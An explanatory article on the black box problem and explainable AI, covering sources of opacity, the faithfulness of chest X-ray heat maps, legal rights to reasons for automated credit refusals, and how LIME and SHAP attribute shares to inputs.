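# The black box problem in regulated and scientific fields, and the limits of explainable AI for generative models

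## What makes a model a black box, and what an explanation is for

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a system where people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system turns one into the other. "People" here means those who have to answer for the output, such as a doctor, a lender, a drug inspector or a scientist who publishes a result. Most systems now called black boxes are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods meant to make such behaviour understandable. The best-known methods date from when the typical model picked one answer from a fixed list ("benign" or "malignant", "approve" or "decline"). They work less well for generative models, which produce open-ended output such as text, images, molecules or genomes, usually by sampling.

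### Where opacity comes from

In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A system's owner may keep it secret, the people it affects may lack the expertise to read it, or it may be too complex for even its developer to understand.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that its scores ignore the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. Publishing the formula would solve this problem. Developers of large commercial language models also usually limit what they share about training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Relins and Birks (2026) observe in *Why Public Service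 AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing, that an organisation that rents a model through a vendor's interface has no access to its internals.

Opacity due to lack of expertise depends on the person. A statistician can understand a simple statistical formula that most of the patients it scores cannot. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defines opacity relative to a person. A process is "epistemically opaque" to someone at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Training removes ordinary opacity but not essential opacity. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for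 any human or group of humans to reproduce.

Large neural networks look essentially opaque in this sense. They contain billions or trillions of parameters (adjustable numbers, most of them the "weights" on connections) and spread information across many units, so researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect every parameter and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

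However, Humphreys's definition depends on which elements count as relevant, and he allows that one reader of a proof may need a step that another can skip. If a manageable set of higher-level features accounted for the computation, a person might not need to follow every multiplication. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from its internal activations and weights, depends on that possibility. It may also replace one kind of opacity with another. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, warn that work on a model's internals requires deep technical expertise and may yield nothing that the people concerned can interpret.

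### How a model turns input into output

Take a network that sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. Early layers tend to pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper ones combine these into more complex patterns. The last layer produces one score, z, for each of the K labels, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

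p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the correct label for many photographs and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes any rules about moles. Still, it is at least clear what explaining the finished model would mean, because the input is a fixed grid of pixels, the output is a number, and the same photograph always produces the same number. One can ask how much each pixel contributed to a probability of 0.92. Feature attribution methods, of which SHAP and LIME are the most widely used, assign each part of the input a number for its share in the output.

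A language model runs on similar machinery with a loop around it. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The layers process these lists, with a mechanism called attention that sets how much each token bears on the others. The last layer gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

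P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model generates a 300-token answer through 300 next-token predictions, each conditional on every token drawn before it. An attribution method can in principle explain any one of these predictions. But an explanation of why "surgery" came after "recommend" is of little use to a doctor who wants to know why the model advised surgery.

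### Why generated output is harder to explain

Counterfactual explanations are harder to define for prompts than for tabular data. For a classifier, a counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a credit applicant who would have received the loan had the amount been $16,000 lower. The loan amount is a column in the credit model's input, but a prompt has no columns, so whoever explains the output must decide whether the units are words, sentences or whole documents. They must also respect the order of the units and choose whether to replace a removed unit with a blank, a synonym or nothing. Different choices produce different explanations of the same output.

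A generative model also doesn't produce a single number to explain. According to the survey *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024), a yes-or-no classification amounts to one bit and a choice among many classes to a few dozen bits at most, while a generated artefact can run to millions. Researchers therefore have to narrow "why this output?" to "why does this output have this property?" Explanations are also hard to reproduce, because the model samples its outputs and can respond differently to the same prompt. Another survey, *Who is Responsible?* (2025), raises this problem for generative models in general. It is worse for counterfactual explanations, because when an edited prompt gives a different output, rerunning the original prompt might have changed the output too.

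As a remedy, Goethals and colleagues propose adding a classifier that scores the generator's output for a property such as toxicity or political leaning. They treat the pair as one system, mask words in the prompt with underscores, and measure how the score changes over repeated runs. This restores a number to explain, but only for properties that a good classifier can score. They assume such a classifier exists, and it is not obvious that one does for whether medical advice is sound.

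Unlike a mole classifier, a language model can write its own explanation. It will give reasons for any answer on request, and many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Relins and Birks argue that the same process generates these justifications and the answer, and that both carry the same risks of error and invention. A police officer who reads a model's risk summary cannot tell whether the reasons beside it reflect the basis of the assessment or merely sound plausible. Relins and Birks rely on other people's experiments and do not test a police system, but the officer's difficulty follows from having only the text to go on.

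### What people want explanations for

Developers want explanations to help them find errors. A bank or an agency may have to justify a decision to a supervisor or a court, and the person affected may want to contest it. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that to contest a decision, people must be able to examine the reasoning, find a specific point they disagree with and challenge it. After something has gone wrong, an investigator has to assign responsibility among those who supplied the data, built the model and acted on its output. Scientists hope to learn about the world, such as what makes a molecule kill bacteria or why a theorem holds. Goethals and colleagues also list building trust and improving customer relations as purposes, and an explanation could do both without being accurate.

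An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus some curves for pairs of features, so a reader can see how each feature affects the prediction. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) explains that asthma actually raises the risk, but the asthma patients in the data had received aggressive care that lowered it.

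The explanation was excellent for finding errors because it described the model exactly and exposed a flaw that would have given asthmatic patients lower priority for a hospital bed. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes how a domain expert could then repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero. But the same explanation was misleading for learning about pneumonia, because anyone who read it as a medical finding would have concluded that asthma protects people.

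### Explaining afterwards, or building a model that people can read

A model is inherently interpretable when its form is simple enough that its computation serves as the explanation. The pneumonia model is one example, and short rule lists and points scores are others. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate step produces, after or alongside the computation it describes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) contrasts the two with the questions "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?"

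Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models and that post-hoc explanation of black boxes does harm. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be an equivalent, readable model, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must differ from the original somewhere. If it is right in 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong.

An explanation can also match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so a rule that uses race could reproduce a model's predictions of rearrest fairly well even if the model never uses race. Rudin thinks this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules about age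 and past crimes, which she reports is equally accurate.

Rudin is most confident about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, so her recommendation to use interpretable models may not extend to other kinds of data. Leonelli accepts her criticism of post-hoc methods but argues that her recommendation is impractical for language models, because no one can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli would instead use a Bayesian network for the reasoning and a language model to read documents in and write results out. The network is an explicit diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify beforehand. The design is untested, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating between ordinary language and the network's variables remains an unsolved problem.

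Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) raise a different doubt in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, whose weights researchers had read as a built-in record of which words influenced a language-processing model's output, until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

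On this view, explanations need to be checked for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems reasonable to a human reader. A system trained to imitate explanations that people wrote will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for that judge.

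Asking people whether they like an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since someone who could tell whether it matched the model would not need it. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

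Researchers therefore test faithfulness by intervening. They change the input, for instance by deleting the words an explanation marks as decisive, and check whether the answer changes. They change the model, by scrambling its weights or training a second model to give the same answers, and compare the new explanations with the original ones. Or they plant a known cause, such as a hint in a question, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

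These tests rest on assumptions. Deletion works cleanly only if each word contributes independently of the others, and comparing two models that give the same answers assumes they reach those answers in the same way, which may not be true. Failing a test is generally better evidence than passing one. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful in every case, because every explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

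The eight cases that follow range from chest X-rays to mathematical proofs. Each covers who demands an explanation and why, which method is meant to supply it, and what the evidence shows about that method's faithfulness. Where validation took the place of an explanation, the case covers what people relied on instead. Validation means documented evidence that a system performs as required for a stated use.

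## Heat maps on chest X-rays

A chest X-ray classifier returns a probability for each finding, say 0.92 for pneumonia, and many products add a coloured overlay on the image. The overlay is often a saliency map, or heat map, which shows a feature attribution as colours, with the largest shares brightest. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) notes that many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software show doctors where an abnormality is supposed to lie. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. A doctor who sees colour in the wrong place should then distrust the probability. This works only if the map reflects what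 the network used and the doctor reads it correctly.

### How a heat map is made

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. Write S_c(x) for the score that a network gives to label c when the input is the image x. For each pixel x_i, the software computes

E_i = ∂S_c / ∂x_i

which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network yields the values for all pixels, and the software colours each pixel by the size of its value. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model that has only two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation consists of the model's own weights.

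In a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to one image, and the resulting maps are often noisy. Several variants are meant to reduce this noise. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at certain points in the backward pass, which produces fine-grained maps.

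Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. A convolutional layer slides many small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector k produces a feature map A^k, a grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. The method then has five steps:

1. Choose a label c and take its score y_c before softmax.
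2. Compute the gradient of y_c with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, and set negative values to zero: L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).
5. Stretch the grid L to the size of the original image and colour it.

Step 4 discards evidence against the label, so a Grad-CAM map for pneumonia doesn't show what lowered the pneumonia score. Step 5 stretches a coarse grid over the X-ray, so the map can't show fine detail. Saporta and colleagues give the grid as 14 × 14 and a typical X-ray as 2000 × 2000 pixels, so each cell covers a square about 140 pixels wide. The stretching also produces the smooth edges of the coloured area.

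### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the trained network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, until all the layers were random, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The images were everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

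The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights changed. Guided Backpropagation maps did not, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more layers were randomized.

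If a map looks the same before and after scrambling, it must come from what the two networks share, the input image and the architecture. It cannot show which features the trained network relies on, because the scrambled network has learned none. Adebayo and colleagues found that the unchanged maps were strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. The strongest edges on a chest X-ray are the ribs, the diaphragm and the border of the heart, so a map that only traced edges would probably look sensible to a radiologist whatever the classifier had learned.

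The test's results for particular methods are less certain than its logic. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained users pick the stronger of two networks even when both made the same prediction, which seems inconsistent with a map that ignores the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the test depends on the images. Its experiments used composite images, for instance with a digit and a shape in each, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the experimenters knew which object a correct map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. An unchanged map is still uninformative, but a method that fails on photographs of birds may pass on other kinds of images, so anyone who wants to use a method on X-rays has to test it on them.

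### Maps against radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, tested eight heat-map methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They used classifiers for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pneumonia, with public sets of 10,675 and 14,863 images. A method passed the weight-scrambling test if its maps before and after scrambling the classifier's weights were less alike than its maps of two different patients. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation passed on both.

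They also measured how well the maps located disease by comparing them with outlines or boxes that mark it. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map colours all the diseased pixels and few others.

| What marks the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
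| Average of all known outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the same picture for every patient, showing where the disease usually appears. This picture beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia. XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image, was the only method to beat it on both diseases, but XRAI failed the scrambling test on both.

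The maps were also unstable. When Arun and colleagues trained the same pneumothorax classifier twice from different random starting points, the similarity between the two sets of maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two networks trained to draw outlines reached 0.976. The instability counts less against the maps, since two networks could reach the same diagnosis from different features, and Arun and colleagues accept that their explanations need not match. They recommend using a network trained for localisation if the doctor wants to know the location.

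Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods on more findings, ten in all, from CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of each finding, and a separate group outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet121 performed best. In the preprint, its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and 76.2% worse for lung lesions. It was 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, whether the map's brightest point fell inside the outline. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a 14 × 14 grid.

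The classifier detected support devices such as tubes and wires with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing), but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Perhaps the network used something other than the device to classify these images, or perhaps it did use the device and the map was wrong. The overlap score is equally low in both cases. Saporta and colleagues warn that in the second case people could reject a sound model because of a bad map, and they conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge which part of an image a model uses.

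A heat map's overlap with a radiologist's outline measures how plausible the map is. *MedicalPatchNet*, a paper on a newer chest X-ray classifier designed to be its own explanation, gives the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist outlines the whole heart, but a saliency method typically highlights only the edges that most help the network tell an enlarged heart from a normal one, so the map scores badly even if it is accurate. The paper also describes two hypothetical explanations of a fracture detector, one that highlights bones and one that highlights the laterality marker, the letter on the film that indicates left or right. Radiologists would prefer the map that highlights bones, even though it would be wrong if the network relied on the marker.

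*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tests the faithfulness of heat maps by keeping only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest and measuring how strongly the classifier still made its prediction. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735, a random selection of the image scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored 0.594. The areas Grad-CAM ranked highest therefore supported the prediction less well than random ones, although its maps had looked more focused to the researchers. They advise caution with the metric because it disagreed with their visual impressions, but this is a weak reason because the metric is supposed to check those impressions. A better reason is that an X-ray with most of its content removed resembles nothing in the training data, so the network may respond to it erratically.

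### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Heat maps have a better record at exposing shortcut learning, in which a network learns a feature that correlates with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. For example, if sick and healthy patients came from different hospitals, the network can learn to tell them apart by a scanner setting or a letter on the film. According to *Mask of Truth*, researchers usually overestimate such a model, which then performs poorly on images from other sources.

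During the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest images. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) examined such detectors with saliency maps and with generative adversarial methods, which synthesise images, and found that the detectors relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease in the lungs. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes this study and gives another example from hospital records, in which a model that predicted deaths in intensive care had learned to use visits from a priest. The visits did predict death, but the predictions would go wrong if the pattern of visits changed.

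DeGrave and colleagues were asking about the detectors in general, not about one patient. Investigators asking that kind of question can look at many maps, notice that the same irrelevant area is highlighted repeatedly, and check their suspicion by other means. A map that highlights a marker outside the lungs is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but one that highlights the lungs is weak reassurance, because the map may be unfaithful or the network may be using something irrelevant in that area. *Developing and Validating Multi-Modal Models for Mortality Prediction in COVID-19 Patients* criticizes published Grad-CAM analyses for often being qualitative, and considers them not rigorous enough for most clinical uses.

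### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether a clinician with a single patient can use a heat map in the same way. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a real chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps.

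Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). The study was too small to exclude a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model are also uncertain, since the intervals for the two groups overlap heavily.

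For the age-biased model, the heat maps highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, where low bone density reveals age, but not the lungs. The maps appear to have been faithful, and clinicians could have used them to notice the flaw. Some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To explain this, the University of Michigan quotes Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand both a model's explanation and what it communicates. The participants were judging written cases in a survey, and people who use one system every day might learn to spot its bad maps. But the experiment undercuts the assumption that an accurate explanation is enough for a doctor to catch a model's mistake.

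### Is the hope false?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) had argued two years earlier that current methods were unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows where the important area is, but not what the network found there. The doctor has to guess, and on seeing colour over a diseased part of the lung will naturally guess that the network recognised the disease. Ghassemi instead proposes using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports. Consistent with this, maps helped investigators find a fault in the COVID-19 detectors but did little for clinicians deciding about a patient in the vignette experiment.

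Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to this and six other criticisms. They concede most of the point for images, because a pixel has no meaning of its own. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But they think the criticism applies much less to health records, where each input already has a meaning. If an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can judge whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction.

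Cinà and colleagues also doubt that individual cases and audits are as separate as Ghassemi and colleagues suppose. Clinicians who check the reasons for single predictions may notice something odd and report it, which would make their checks part of the monitoring. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations cannot replace clinical trials, but they expect explanations to help developers discard implausible models before an expensive trial begins. They answer the objection that users misread explanations by saying that researchers misread p-values too, and that the remedy is training.

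The reply about monitoring is the weakest of these for chest X-rays. It depends on clinicians recognising bad heat maps, and in the vignette experiment heat maps of bones did not reliably make them wary. Training might change that, but Cinà and colleagues offer no trial in which it did. The reply about health records is stronger, but familiar input names only make an attribution easier to read, so it is still unclear whether the glucose value drove the prediction.

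### When the model writes the report

All of these tests used classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Other models write the radiology report, and Liu and colleagues published work on generating chest X-ray reports as early as 2019. Grad-CAM can in principle be applied to these models too, because Selvaraju and colleagues designed it so that the score y_c can be the score of one word in a caption instead of a diagnosis. The software would then produce a separate map for each word of the report.

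Such maps would have all the problems described so far and some new ones. Suppose a model writes "small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" in a report. When the model generates "effusion", the words "left pleural" have already made it likely, but a map drawn over the image doesn't show that influence. "No pneumothorax" is even harder to map, because an absent pneumothorax has no location to highlight. For the same reason, a radiologist couldn't draw an outline to check the map against.

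## Reasons for a refused credit application

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells automated credit assessments, had rated her not creditworthy, and she wanted to know how it had reached that rating. Her case led to the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what European Union law entitles people to know about automated decisions.

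The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer, called CK in the judgment, that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not met its duty. The company sent her nothing more, and the Vienna city authority declined to enforce the ruling.

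CK took the authority to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what information the company had to give her. The expert wanted nearly full disclosure: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what it told her.

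The Vienna court then referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which set a different standard. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, however complex the processing. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

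The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful to the model. Leonelli argues that legal rights to explanation are weak because they do not require this, but that is hard to maintain for the GDPR after the judgment. The greater weakness now is that explanations are hard to check. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much CK may see. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases, but it did not give CK the means to test the explanation herself.

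This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court had already held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system, a category that includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. An applicant who believes that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That wording might allow the lender to say little more than that the score was decisive and fell below the threshold.

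Applicants probably won't be able to rely on Article 86 for a while. The 2026 amendments to the Act moved the duties for this class of high-risk system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so someone could argue that it applies already, but it depends on the same high-risk classification.

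### The American duty to give specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender may simply give "length of residence" as a reason. But in a passage quoted by the CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus, it requires the lender to disclose the "actual reasons for denial" even when their connection to creditworthiness is unclear. An American applicant therefore learns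 less than CK should, but the reasons given must be the ones that led to the refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this duty to opaque models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that the duty still applied to credit decisions that use complex algorithms, even if a black-box model made the reasons difficult to identify. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal reasons for the decision.

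The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the agency's published interpretation of the law but did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B has no exemption for lenders whose models are hard to interpret.

### LIME

A lender that uses a traditional scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal in the points the applicant scored, but one that uses a neural network or a large collection of decision trees needs another method. Feature attribution is usually proposed. LIME and SHAP, two such methods, give each field in the application a share of the model's output, much as heat maps do for the pixels in an image. The draft European rule on AI in medicine manufacturing also names both.

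Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). For a refused application it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, with different incomes, debts, numbers of missed payments and so on.
2. Run the lender's model on each copy and record the approval chance.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the real application.
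4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces the recorded chances as well as possible, with the closest copies counting most.
5. Report the coefficients of that formula as the inputs' shares.

If f is the lender's model and g the simple formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight of each copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of g.

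The coefficients describe g, so they describe f only to the extent that g matches f near the applicant. How well it matches depends on choices unrelated to the lender's decision, such as how the software alters the copies and how fast the weights fall with distance. In a wide neighbourhood the straight line has to approximate a curve, while in a narrow one it follows small irregularities.

Leonelli objects that post-hoc explanations can differ greatly between nearly identical inputs even when the prediction stays the same, and regards this as unavoidable when a simple function approximates a complex one. The objection is too sweeping, because a model may really treat two similar applicants differently, for instance if they fall on opposite sides of a learned threshold. However, LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same application can also give different coefficients, and that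 difference can't come from the model because it hasn't changed.

### SHAP and the choice of reference person

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's approval chance and that of a reference person. The share of input i is

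φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output for a hybrid person who has the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference person's values for the rest. The last bracket is the change in the approval chance when the hybrid also takes on the applicant's value for i. The fraction in front averages this change over every possible order of swapping in the applicant's values.

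Suppose a model uses only income and missed payments, and gives an applicant with a low income and many missed payments a 0.05 chance of approval. The table shows the chances for two possible reference persons and the resulting shares.

| | Reference person A | Reference person B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference person as is | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| With the applicant's income | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| With the applicant's missed payments | 0.20 | 0.25 |
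| With both, which is the applicant | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Share of income** | −0.125 | −0.20 |
| **Share of missed payments** | −0.325 | −0.05 |

Two inputs can be swapped in two orders, so each order counts for half. Starting from A, swapping in the applicant's income first lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. Swapping it in second lowers the chance from 0.20 to 0.05, a change of −0.15. The average is −0.125. For missed payments, the changes are −0.30 and −0.35, which average −0.325. The two shares add up to −0.45, the difference between the applicant's chance and A's.

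The main reason for the refusal is missed payments when the applicant is compared with A, but income when the applicant is compared with B. Both columns use the same model and the same applicant. The figures are consistent with A having a good payment record and B earning more than A but having missed more payments. The applicant's payment record is not much worse than B's, so it explains little of the difference. Each reason is correct for its own comparison, but an applicant whose refusal notice names a single main reason can't tell from it which comparison the lender made.

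Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley's rule is the only one of its kind that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the difference they divide. People often cite this uniqueness as a reason to prefer SHAP, but it holds only after someone has decided what v(S) means. The software usually averages over a sample of past applicants instead of using one reference person, so the lender has to choose a sample rather than choose between A and B.

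The commentary on Regulation B gives lenders that use scoring systems a similar choice. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore both follow the commentary and send the same person different reasons.

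The hybrids can also be unrealistic. If one column holds monthly income and another holds monthly loan repayments, a hybrid may have repayments larger than its income, a combination absent from the model's training data. A variant of SHAP avoids this by filling in values that are realistic given the ones already fixed. But it can then give a share to a column that the model doesn't use, because that column correlates with one it does use. Such a column could not be one of the actual reasons for the refusal, which Regulation B requires lenders to give.

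With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. For most kinds of model, evaluating them all would take too much computation, so the software makes a further approximation by evaluating a sample.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues studied how often explanation methods conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement. Most of the data scientists had met the problem in their own work. They cared about whether two methods named the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output.

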